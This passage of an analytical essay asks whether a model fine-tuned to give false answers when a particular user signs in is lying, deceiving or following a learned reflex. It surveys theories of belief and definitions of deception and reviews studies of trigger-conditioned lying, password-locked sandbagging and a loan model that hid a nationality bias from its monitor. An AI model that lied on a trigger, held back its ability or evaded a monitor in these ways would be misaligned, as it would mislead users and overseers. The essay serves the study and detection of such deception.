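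Their rule makes test cases much harder to obtain. To label "Sydney" a lie, a researcher has to establish what the model believes while it answers Maria, which Cooney and colleagues point out is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build tests from lies that some method can already detect in at least some setting. Under the general-belief rule, they can often learn what the model believes by asking the question without the cue.

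The in-context rule is closer to what people ordinarily mean by lying. The general-belief rule covers falsehoods that are well worth catching, but calling them all lies can cause confusion about what a detector has missed. Repeated questioning could expose a trained reflex to answer falsely, which a probe cannot find by reading the model at the moment it answers.

### Belief as something stored, belief as a pattern in behaviour

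Philosophers draw a related distinction between standing and occurrent belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Harry always has the standing belief that plaid ties are hideous, but he has the occurrent belief only on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind. The general-belief rule requires only a standing belief that Canberra is the capital. The in-context rule requires something more like an occurrent belief, or at least one that is active while the model answers Maria.

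It is still unclear what would make anything in a language model a belief of either kind. Two theories that bear on the dispute differ in how they treat a true answer that the model stores but doesn't use.

On the representational theory, believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot whose memory contains a sentence, in machine language, meaning that water is H₂O. The robot believes this only if it is also apt to retrieve the sentence when it is relevant, draw conclusions from it and use it in deciding how to get what it wants.

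*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four requirements for a representation inside a language model to count as a belief. Roughly, the representation should be accurate about things the model is in a position to know, coherent across related statements, and uniform in form across subjects, and the model should use it. Accuracy and coherence are not enough by themselves, partly because many internal structures would pass the usual coherence tests without being beliefs.

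For the Maria model, the requirement that a model use the information it stores matters most. Suppose its weights still contain the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital. If the model tells Maria that the capital is Sydney, but uses the stored fact when she asks where Australia's parliament meets, then it believes the capital is Canberra and says otherwise. If her signature blocks all use of the fact, the model has the information but arguably lacks the belief while it talks to her.

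A harder case is a model that retrieves "Canberra" only to replace it with another city. The representation affects the answer, but nothing in the model treats it as true. The theory doesn't settle whether that role is close enough to belief.

The rival theory is interpretationism, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett developed through what he calls the intentional stance. We can predict a diver's path from the laws of physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from the heart's function. But if a woman is boarding up her windows and stocking up on provisions, the easiest way to predict what she will do next is to suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having that belief consists in behaving in a way that fits this sort of pattern, whatever is going on in her head.

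Smith and colleagues adopt the view that a language model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. They chose this view partly because it is more permissive than requiring an explicit representation, which on their view might be enough for belief but isn't necessary.

On this theory, if a stored "Canberra" affects nothing the model does with Maria, it isn't a belief the model holds in their conversations, because mentioning it wouldn't help anyone predict them. An interpretationist looks at the rest of the model's behaviour. Suppose the model tells Maria that Australia's capital is Sydney, but plans a route to Canberra when she asks for help travelling to the capital. We can then predict more of its behaviour by assuming that it believes the capital is Canberra but says Sydney than by assuming that it believes the capital is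 Sydney. An interpretationist could conclude this without finding "Canberra" anywhere in the model's activations.

### When the answers fit more than one belief

Predicting what a model will say from what it believes requires an assumption about what it is trying to do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), in its survey of theories of belief, gives a definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that shows why. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true. We would expect the answer "Sydney" from a model that wants to inform Maria and believes that the capital is Sydney, but also from one that wants to mislead her and believes that the capital is Canberra.

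Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing two lets us make a reasonable guess at the third. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, mate or escape, and then work out its beliefs from what it does. Observers of a language model are often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. If the model only chats, they also have no actions to compare with what it says.

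Interpretationism can nevertheless be tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three domains, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. For every case they put 16 different requests to each model, some asking for a probability, some for a decision and some offering a bet. They supposed that the model has a single degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, about each case, and that the chance of a "yes" on decision *j* depends on it as follows:

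$$\operatorname{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* = 1 means "yes", logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *α<sub>j</sub>* and *β<sub>j</sub>* are numbers fitted to that kind of request. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly around 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. This is good evidence that it is useful to describe strong models as having beliefs, at least in decisions of this kind.

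Under the same formula, a lie and a switched belief can be indistinguishable. Because logit(1 − *z*) equals −logit(*z*), replacing *z* with 1 − *z* and reversing the sign of every *β<sub>j</sub>* leaves all the predicted decisions unchanged. So if the Maria model believes a statement but reverses every decision that depends on it, the formula fits it exactly as well as it fits a model that disbelieves the statement and acts sincerely. Smolin and Wilder avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the probabilities a model states are centred on its actual degree of belief. That is reasonable for an ordinary model, but it assumes away the problem for one that may be lying. To tell the two apart from behaviour, researchers need something the reversal doesn't affect, such as the route to Canberra.

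If the cue affects all of the model's relevant behaviour, the theories disagree. Dennett and his fellow interpretationist Donald Davidson both accept that two incompatible interpretations can sometimes be equally good, with no further fact about which is correct. Smith and colleagues also accept some indeterminacy, but their example is milder. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. A representationalist can hold that there is still a fact about what the Maria model believes, determined by its internal states.

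The general-belief rule also assumes that a single believer takes part in all of the model's conversations. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users are talking to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of a conversation, and that these have "quasi-beliefs". If he is right, what the model tells another user is evidence about a different believer, and may not show whether this one is lying.

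Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, branched the conversation, and compared the beliefs they inferred for each branch. They found that the beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, and concluded that it is sometimes useful to distinguish what one instance of a model believes from what the underlying model believes. This favours the in-context rule, which works whichever of the two has the beliefs.

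### Whether the cue changes the right answer

In many experiments on lying, researchers infer that a model believes an answer in one context because it gave that answer in another. Smith and colleagues object that changing the context can change the belief. They told Google's model Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. It was then very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise, and they conclude that the instruction seems to have changed what it believed about its identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. When they gave models elaborate fictional roles, such as a secret agent guarding classified documents, the models almost always stopped roleplaying when told to. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to believe a prompt it finds plausible.

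They use the same reasoning to argue that training may lead a model to treat a trigger as changing which answer is "right". For the Maria model, the argument is roughly that it already had a strong tendency to give right answers before the new training, and could already adjust them to the setting. The new examples show that "Sydney" is the target when Maria signs, but they don't show why. The model could fit them by learning to depart from the right answer, or by keeping its old tendency and learning that her signature marks a setting with different right answers.

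The argument is sound as a warning, but "right" can mean either *true* or *called for*. If it means *true*, the model thinks Australia's capital is Sydney when it talks to Maria. If it means *called for*, the model could still know that Sydney is the wrong answer, just as players in a game that requires wrong answers know the true ones.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. Its accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to about 12%, and an internal pattern that had separated true answers from false ones also reversed. They suggest the pattern may have reflected what behaviour the model considers correct, which normally matches the truth because training rewards true answers. They also think role-play explains many of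 the changes they saw in longer conversations better than a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs does.

If Maria's signature only makes "Sydney" the expected answer, the model may still know that the answer is false, in which case it is lying under both rules. The model is sincere only if the signature changes what it takes to be true.

That stronger kind of switch is easier to imagine for some training targets than for others. A model that learned to name the largest city might have come to read "capital" in Maria's messages as "largest city", and its answer would then be true in that sense. Wang and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in "Today is opposite day. The sky is not blue", where the second sentence may mean that the sky is blue.

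The Maria model, though, is an avoider and has no such rule to follow. When Maria asks about Peru for the first time, no example from training supplies a new "fact" for the model to believe. It might have memorised false beliefs about the questions it was trained on, but it is much harder to see how it could have acquired them about questions it had never been asked. Beliefs in well-known facts may also be hard to replace. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models on invented documents to implant false beliefs. The results were mixed, and the method failed more often when the belief was implausible.

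Training strongly affects how far a false answer carries over into a model's other behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues had models state false claims, then challenged the models on those claims and separately asked questions whose answers depended on them. A model fine-tuned to speak as historical figures stood by the figures' outdated beliefs only 14% of the time and reasoned from them 35% of the time. Models trained into broad misalignment, which were tested on a different set of claims, stood by them 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. On an interpretational view, the role-playing model hardly believed its claims, and the misaligned models came considerably closer to believing theirs.

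Maria could try the same thing by asking the model where Australia's parliament meets. If it says Canberra, that is evidence that its belief about the capital hasn't switched, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the model organises what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts beliefs that work like a map with beliefs that work like a list of sentences. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else, but changing one sentence in a list can leave the others unchanged. A model whose beliefs work like a list could sincerely believe, while talking to Maria, both that Sydney is the capital and that the parliament meets in Canberra.

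## Whether the behaviour is deception or a learned reflex

Even if the model believes, while talking to Maria, that the capital is Canberra, it could say "Sydney" without trying to mislead her. Most definitions of lying concern how a statement relates to the speaker's own beliefs, while deception concerns the speaker's actual or intended effect on someone else's. Researchers disagree about whether deception requires an aim. Much of their vocabulary comes from biology, because biologists had to describe animals that mislead predators without, as far as anyone can tell, having thoughts about them.

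### Stick insects, opossums and poker players

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. Their version has three levels:

- In passive deception, an animal misleads others simply by how it looks. A stick insect's body resembles a twig, and the insect cannot stop resembling one.
- In conditioned deception, the behaviour responds to the surroundings, but instinct or training is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden, perhaps only because whining has got it outside before.
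- In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player with a weak hand bets heavily because she expects her opponent to think it is strong and fold. If she expected him to see through the bluff, she would play differently.

The original scale separates innate behaviour, like the opossum's, from learned behaviour, like the dog's. Smith and colleagues merge the two because they see no obvious counterpart to this difference in language models. They note that one could call everything such a model does reflexive, or call it all learned conditioning. They still think it useful to separate responses to a cue from responses that depend on inferring someone's state of mind.

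Smith and colleagues place a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly when the user is called Alice (the Maria model with a different name) at the conditioned level. Its false answers depend on a trigger, as the opossum's collapse does, and they think it is probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything. They also note that models trained to lie often make little effort to hide it, which suggests that the lying is not very strategic, and that narrow training tends to favour simple habits. In one of their examples, a model was rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and a second copy of the model could then act on the bias after reading those descriptions. The model might have been planning to fool the monitor, or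 it might just have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit because the training was so narrow, which is at least as true of the Maria model's training.

Smith and colleagues offer these only as reasons to expect a conditioned response. They suggest checking whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, conditioning is the more likely explanation. The equivalent test for the Maria model is to vary what Maria already believes.

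Even if they are right about the level, the model's answer need not be a learned reflex in the full sense, which would mean that no belief about its falsity plays a part. The scale ranks behaviour by whether expectations about the listener's mind help to produce it. It was made for signals such as a limp body or a whine, which an animal can give without believing or disbelieving anything. A language model makes statements, so it could use its knowledge that "Sydney" is false to choose that word without having any expectations about Maria. That model would be at the conditioned level but could still be knowingly saying something false.

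### Deception without intention

The broadest definitions of deception don't depend on the deceiver's state of mind. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. They are concerned with risk, and they think what matters for risk is whether the system behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. Their examples range from Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding, to chatbots that repeat popular myths because they imitate human writing. They also cite a finding that language models give more of these inaccurate answers when the user appears less educated. This is similar to the Maria model, except that the cue is the user's apparent education and no developer set out to produce the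 effect.

By this definition, the Maria model deceives. It systematically gives Maria false answers that she is likely to believe, and training shaped those answers to match a set of targets, not to be true. Park and colleagues argue that even if language models only play roles, a model can learn to play a deceptive one, and people need to watch for it. They also argue that even if models merely predict the next word without understanding, the difference between predictions that mislead people and those that don't still matters.

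The definition suits a regulator, who has to protect Maria whatever is going on inside the model. But it doesn't distinguish between a knowing falsehood, a reflex and a switched belief, because all three leave her with the same false belief. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's definition has the same limitation. It counts a statement as deceptive if it tends to move the listener's beliefs away from those she would hold with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that this also covers honest mistakes. Suppose a woman's phone shows the wrong date, and she uses it to convince a friend that it is Tuesday. He ends up with a false belief, but she was mistaken and didn't deceive him. Thormann accepts that Tarsney was not trying to define strategic deception, which is what researchers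 who build deception detectors usually have in mind.

Accounts based on signals add the condition that the deceiver must benefit. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, start from a definition Mitchell gave for animals. Under that definition, a receiver registers a signal from a sender and responds in the usual way, because the signal normally means that something is the case. This time it isn't, and the sender benefits from the response. When an opossum goes limp, the predator treats it as a corpse, because limp bodies usually are corpses, and the opossum survives.

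Taylor and Bergen count a language model's output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, from its training data or the conversation, and if a trusting, rational listener would help the model carry out its instructions by acting on it. They tested models in two-player games in which a model chose a move and could announce a different one. A false announcement counts as deception in a competitive game, where it can win points, but only as misrepresentation in a control game called Nihilism, where every outcome scores zero.

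The answer to Maria looks more like a move in Nihilism. It contradicts a truth available to the model, but her mistake about Australia doesn't help the model follow any instruction. Suppose a tourist board in Sydney deploys the model and instructs it to keep visitors away from Canberra. Her mistake then serves the instruction, so the answer "Sydney" becomes deceptive. On this definition, the answer would be deceptive even if the model ignored the instruction and the name alone triggered the answer, exactly as before.

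Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give a more formal version. A signal is deceptive if it meets these conditions:

- What the receiver does next brings the sender an actual or potential gain.
- The receiver's action is a rational response to what the receiver now believes.
- The receiver's belief differs from the sender's.

If Maria books a flight to Sydney to see Parliament House, she acts rationally given what she believes, but the model gains nothing from it. The reward the model received in training for false answers doesn't count as a gain, because the definition requires the gain to come from what the listener does, and the training loss never depended on anything Maria did.

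Chen and colleagues want a definition that does not depend on the system having anything like mental states, but their last condition refers to the sender's belief. If Maria's name switches what the model takes to be true, she and the model agree about Sydney, so there is no deception. Applying the definition to a cue-trained model therefore requires first working out what the model believes, which the definition was supposed to avoid. Chen and colleagues also offer observable signs for telling deception from ordinary error. A deceptive signal becomes more likely the more useful it is to the sender, recurs in similar contexts, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. The answers to Maria recur reliably and could well change what she does, but nothing in the training would make them more frequent when misleading her is useful.

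### Deception as an aim

Saying that a model deceives Maria on purpose requires a definition of purpose that applies to machines. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if it would have done just as well by taking some other action, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still light the fire for the money, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would.

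Ward and other colleagues built a definition of deception on this idea, which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate. A speaker S deceives a target T about a claim if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T falsely believes the claim, and
3. S does not believe it.

A small war game illustrates deception. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this move, but not the player's strength, and decides whether to attack. The player scores 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for making the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The opponent does best to attack only when the player retreats. A weak player therefore defends, because it scores 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating and being attacked. If it were certain that the opponent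 would not attack, it would retreat, since retreating would score 3 and defending only 2. This shows that it defends in order to prevent an attack. The weak player is deceiving the opponent because it intentionally causes the opponent to believe that it is strong, which is false and which the player does not itself believe.

The definition also treats belief as a pattern of behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. This separates two versions of the Maria model. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney and the model learned of it, a version that avoids the right answer would stop saying "Sydney" to Maria and name another city. A version that sincerely takes Sydney to be the capital when Maria asks would keep saying "Sydney". The first version therefore does not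 believe what it tells Maria, and it meets condition 3.

Condition 1 is harder to meet. Suppose Maria is certain to book her flight to Sydney whatever the model says. If an answer's only value to the model is that it matches the training target, "Canberra" would still be worse than the false answer, because the target is false whatever Maria does. Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For an agent to intend an outcome, its action must be able to influence the outcome, and the outcome must influence what the agent values. The model's answer influences Maria's travel plans, but her plans don't influence the training loss.

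This argument assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model values what its training measured. Smith and colleagues point out that reducing the loss is a very abstract goal, and that we shouldn't expect a model to have it in any psychological sense, just as animals don't think about spreading their genes. If training happened to give the model the aim of misleading Maria, we couldn't infer that aim from the loss.

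Ward and colleagues therefore also give a purely behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent then acts differently. They tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 gave its original answer in order to get the user medical help.

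Another of their trials shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily, but taken at face value, the result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Similarly, if Maria writes that she already believes the capital is Sydney, the model may change its answer to correct or flatter her belief, and not because it no longer needs to mislead her.

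Thormann takes a middle position, replacing beliefs and desires with less demanding states called "g-beliefs" and "g-desires". A system has them if its internal states meet two conditions. First, a g-belief that *p* and a g-desire that *q* must together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. Second, it must be possible to change either one without the other, and doing so must change the behaviour. A thermostat barely qualifies, because its measured temperature and its target can vary separately. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight does not, because the information that a predator is near and the instruction to run are a single state.

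On this account, a system strategically deceives someone if its behaviour gives that person a false belief, the system g-believes the opposite, and it behaves this way because it g-desires that the person have the false belief and g-believes that the behaviour will produce it. Thormann argues that this definition excludes conditioned reflexes, and cites Smith and colleagues' category of conditioned deception as an example.

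The Maria model comes closer to deception than the alarm call does. Without Maria's name, it would use its stored fact about Australia's capital to answer correctly. If it stored a different capital, it would avoid a different answer with Maria. The fact and the cue can vary separately, like the thermostat's reading and its target. So the model plausibly has a g-belief that the capital is Canberra and, when Maria's name appears, something like a g-desire to give a false answer. Khilar's model, which copies the city the user suggests, would not come as close, because it uses no fact about the capital. But the Maria model has shown no sign of a g-desire about Maria's beliefs. On Thormann's terms, it seems to say false things by design without strategically deceiving anyone.

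The table gives the verdict on the Maria model under each definition, assuming that it believes the capital is Canberra.

| Definition | What it requires | Is "Sydney" deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth | Yes |
| Taylor and Bergen | Contradicting an available truth in a way that would serve the model's instructions | No, unless its instructions give it a use for her mistake |
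| Chen and colleagues | A gain from what the listener does, on the strength of a belief that the speaker does not share | No, because nothing she does benefits the model |
| Ward, as restated by Sahbane and colleagues | Intentionally causing the listener's decision through a false belief that the speaker does not share | Only if influencing her decision is a reason for the answer |
| Thormann | A g-desire that the listener believe something false, and a g-belief that the statement will achieve it | Only if the model has states of that kind about Maria |

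### What explains the answer

Researchers usually have to infer deception from a transcript, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how easily that can go wrong. A machine could flip one coin to decide whether it says it will or won't trade on insider information, and another to decide whether it says it will or won't admit this. A quarter of the time, it would say that it will trade and won't admit it. That transcript looks deceitful, but the machine did not select the words because of their effect on anybody. For Shkolnikov, the question is whether deception helps to explain why the system selected the output, and he describes four mistakes that researchers make in answering it.

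A model's later report is not reliable evidence of its earlier state. In one experiment, two models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Each model was then in exactly the same state in every run, so it could not have held different choices in different runs. Yet when asked afterwards which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten. When a secret choice was instead written into the conversation, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. If Maria asks the model afterwards whether it knew that "Sydney" was wrong, and it answers yes, it may likewise be working out that answer on being asked, so the answer doesn't establish what the model represented when it first replied to her.

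Another mistake is to assume that a sampled answer is the model's most probable one. Chat systems often pick the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, so a model can produce a false answer even when it gives the true one a higher probability. This doesn't apply to the Maria model if it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, because the false answer is then the most probable one.

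A preference for a false answer may also have nothing to do with misleading anyone. Shkolnikov's example is a trading agent that has to report whether it used an insider tip. Denying a tip it used protects its profits, while confessing to one it didn't use gains it nothing. A model that favours only the useful falsehood is responding to the advantage of misleading its listener. He found some sensitivity of this kind, since both models were more inclined to conceal a tip from a manager who did not already know about it. The Maria model learned to give false answers whether or not they were useful to anyone, so its preference for "Sydney" is so far only a preference for a false answer.

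The last mistake is to credit the model with devising the strategy. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the script's author devised the deception. Shkolnikov likewise argues that sleeper agents, models that researchers train to misbehave on a trigger, show that a deceptive policy can persist, but not that the model came up with it. In the Maria case, the developer, not the model, chose to have Maria told false things.

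This is a good reason not to cite cue-trained models as evidence that AI systems develop deceptive plans of their own, but a much weaker reason to say that cue-trained models don't deceive. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead the recipient and achieve an objective, but allows the objective to come from outside the system. Similarly, a person who reads out a script they know is false, so that people will believe it, is deceiving them even if someone else wrote it.

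### "It is only a learned mapping"

A common argument against calling "Sydney" a lie is that the model only applies a mapping from inputs to outputs that it learned in training. On this view, Maria's name is part of the input, a wrong city is the output, and there is nothing more to explain.

The description is accurate, but it applies equally to the correct answers the model gives everyone else, and to everything any language model has written. If coming from training were enough to stop an answer from being a lie, no language model could lie, however elaborate its plans. By the same reasoning, the poker program Pluribus never bluffs, because it learned to bluff in training. People learn to lie and bluff too. A child discovers that denying things sometimes prevents punishment, and a poker player learns from her losses when to bluff, but we still say that the child is lying and the player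 is bluffing. For Thormann, a history of learning or design even counts in favour of belief, since a state can be a g-belief only if it exists because of what it does, for instance because it proved useful in training.

The word "mapping" does not help the argument either, because a mapping specifies which output goes with which input, but not how a system gets from one to the other. If one program multiplies every pair of numbers up to a hundred and another looks up stored answers, they have the same mapping over that range. The argument depends on the word "only", which implies that nothing relevant to lying happens between Maria's name and the false answer. That may be true, but it is a claim about the model's mechanism, and the fact that the model was trained this way does not establish it.

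A lookup table is an extreme case of a system that can say false things without lying. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. Smith and colleagues use a similar table as an example of a system whose lies no detector could find by examining its internals. Suppose a skilled human liar writes a reply to every question Maria might ask, and a computer stores the replies. When she asks for the capital of Australia, the computer finds the matching row and prints "Sydney", as the liar would. It doesn't use any fact about Australia to find the row, and changing the row that gives other users the capital wouldn't change Maria's. The person who wrote the replies may be lying to her through the machine, but the machine itself is not lying. Since its outputs are identical to the liar's, the difference must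 be in how it produces them.

The Maria model cannot be a complete table of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible messages of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to store in a few billion weights. The model also gives plausible wrong answers to questions that were not in its training data, so it must compute something. Smith and colleagues acknowledge, though, that there are intermediate designs, which resemble Blockhead to varying degrees. The model might retrieve the cities it associates most strongly with Australia, remove the one it has stored as the capital, and output the strongest remaining one. This is a real computation that uses the truth, but it could still be a reflex.

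Those who favour the reflex explanation can draw on the history of animal research. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare current studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, but they seldom asked whether there was a more ordinary explanation. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues urge AI researchers to rule out ordinary explanations before describing a model's behaviour in mental terms.

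A learned reflex would explain everything in the Maria model's transcript. Training rewarded wrong answers after Maria's name, and a mechanism that rules out the stored capital as an answer would produce them. This mechanism needs no aim concerning Maria and no representation of "Sydney" as false. The stored capital does affect the answer, but a thermostat's reading also affects the heating, and few people would say that a thermostat knows it is cold. Unless some observation doesn't fit this explanation, there is no reason to suppose that the model is lying.

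The best argument against favouring a reflex because it is the more mundane explanation is that training may produce deception more easily. Before fine-tuning, the model had already read countless human lies and could write convincing dialogue for a character who lies. Summerfield and colleagues themselves think it reasonable to assume that models can copy and generalise the schemes that people describe in writing. Because training builds on these abilities, getting the model to respond to Maria's name as a character who knows the truth and says something else might take smaller changes to the weights than creating a new mechanism for suppressing capitals. Smith and colleagues expect a reflex but allow that fine-tuning could lead a model to adopt a deceptive strategy. They cite experiments in which training on a narrow task made models misbehave much more widely.

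Failing to find a lie inside the model would not prove the reflex explanation right either. Smith and colleagues mention chess programs that often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. An opponent can come to expect these moves, although the program may have no component that represents a discovered attack. The program searches through possible continuations and often arrives at that kind of move. Dishonesty in a model could similarly be a regular pattern in its behaviour, with no single internal state behind it.

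The reflex view is stronger on deception in the demanding sense, which requires an aim concerning Maria, because such an aim could only be a by-product of the training. It is less clear whether the model knows its answer is false. An avoider uses the right answer to produce a wrong one, so its computation contains the ingredients of a knowing falsehood, but its training doesn't reveal how the model combines them.

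## What behavioural tests show

Researchers can learn more about how a cue-trained model produces false answers by giving it tasks its training did not cover. The simplest test is to ask new questions of the same type. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA. The cue for a false answer was the speaker label "Assistant 2" instead of "Assistant 1", regardless of who was asking.

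As Assistant 2, the models also very reliably gave false answers to questions that were not in the training data. Most of these answers were plausible. When asked who developed Windows 95, for example, the models named a company. Pacchiardi and colleagues concluded that the models had "learned to lie in some sense" and that training had not simply overwritten what they knew.

The second half of that conclusion is well supported, because the same weights still produced the true answers as Assistant 1. The first half depends on what "in some sense" covers. False answers to new questions show that a model has not just memorised a list of false answers, but not that it represents its answer as false when it speaks as Assistant 2. It could have learned from the training dialogues to write the lines of a character who lies, or of one who is sincerely wrong about everything.

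### What a run of wrong answers proves

Suppose the Maria model answers 200 new questions, each with four options, and gets every one wrong. A model with no information about the answers would miss each question with probability 0.75, so the chance that it would miss all of them is

$$0.75^{200} \approx 10^{-25}$$

Real models occasionally answer correctly when cued to answer falsely. Even if the Maria model gets 10 of the 200 questions right, when guessing would get about 50, the chance of a guesser scoring that low is about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, so something in the model's computation must depend on which option is correct.

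This assumes that an ignorant model's errors are random, but they could be systematic. Many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If Maria's name makes the model answer as a misinformed person would, the model could get question after question wrong by drawing on common misconceptions, without using the truth. Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue does not rule this out, because the model might draw on the misconceptions only when the cue is present.

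Researchers could rule out common misconceptions as the source of a model's false answers by asking about facts that nobody has misconceptions about. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote some questions of this kind, such as which day of the week Socrates was born on, and gave the "true" answer in the prompt. But they used these questions only on models they had instructed to lie, because their fine-tuned models worked without a prompt.

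A model that follows a fixed wrong rule, such as naming the largest city instead of the capital, can get all 200 questions wrong, just like a model that deliberately avoids the correct answer. This happens if every question is about a place such as Australia, Turkey or California, where the largest city is not the capital. Adding places such as France and Japan, where it is, distinguishes the two models, because the one following the rule gets these right and the one avoiding the correct answer still gets them wrong.

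When a model is trained to imitate a weaker one, its score gives no sign that it is avoiding correct answers. If the weaker model answers 120 of the 200 questions correctly, a good imitation will also get about 120 right, which is far better than guessing. The 80 errors don't show that the imitator knew the right answers either, since it may have predicted those errors from the way weaker models tend to go wrong. Researchers need other evidence of what the imitator knows.

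### A model locked with a password

Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in a much more capable imitator. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, on a standard set of mathematics problems. They trained it to imitate solutions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, when the prompt contained the correct password, and solutions by a weaker one, Claude Haiku 3.5, when the password was missing or wrong.

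One problem asks for the largest prime factor of the sum of the binary numbers 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100000000. With the password, the model converts the numbers to decimal, adds them to get 511, factors that into 7 × 73 and answers 73. Without the password, it gets a sum of 512 and answers 512, which is even and therefore not prime. These look like the mistakes of a weak student, which the training was meant to produce.

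To decide when the model is lying, Wang and colleagues compare its accuracy on each problem with and without the password. They consider only problems that it gets right at least 75% of the time with the password, and say that it lies on one of these if its accuracy falls by at least 20 percentage points without the password. A fall from 90% to 75%, for example, doesn't count as lying.

The rule picks out problems that the model can solve and on which it underperforms, but it is silent on why. Wang and colleagues raise three doubts themselves:

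- The model may believe that its wrong answers are correct.
- Its beliefs may vary so much with the context that it makes little sense to ask what it "really" believes.
- It may be confused while solving the problem and fail to notice errors that it would recognise in most other contexts.

They would still call the answer a lie in the third case, because their definition requires only a general belief that the answer is false. They offer three pieces of evidence against the first two doubts and describe this evidence as significant but not definitive.

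Researchers quoted the password-locked model's solutions back to it, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. The AUROC was 0.87, so even without the password the model can recognise most of the errors it makes in that condition. This is good evidence against a thorough switch in belief. But checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and an honest student who gives 512 as a prime number may notice the mistake on rereading. It would help to know how well Claude Haiku 3.5 spots errors in its own solutions. If it did nearly as well, the locked model's ability to spot its errors would be weak evidence that it had been holding back.

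They also had the model continue the conversation by writing the user's next message. After a wrong solution, this invented user pointed out a mistake 77% of the time. After a correct solution, it did so 40% of the time. Because false alarms are so common, a single admission proves little. If a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is wrong after an admission is

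$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.77}{0.5 \times 0.77 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.66$$

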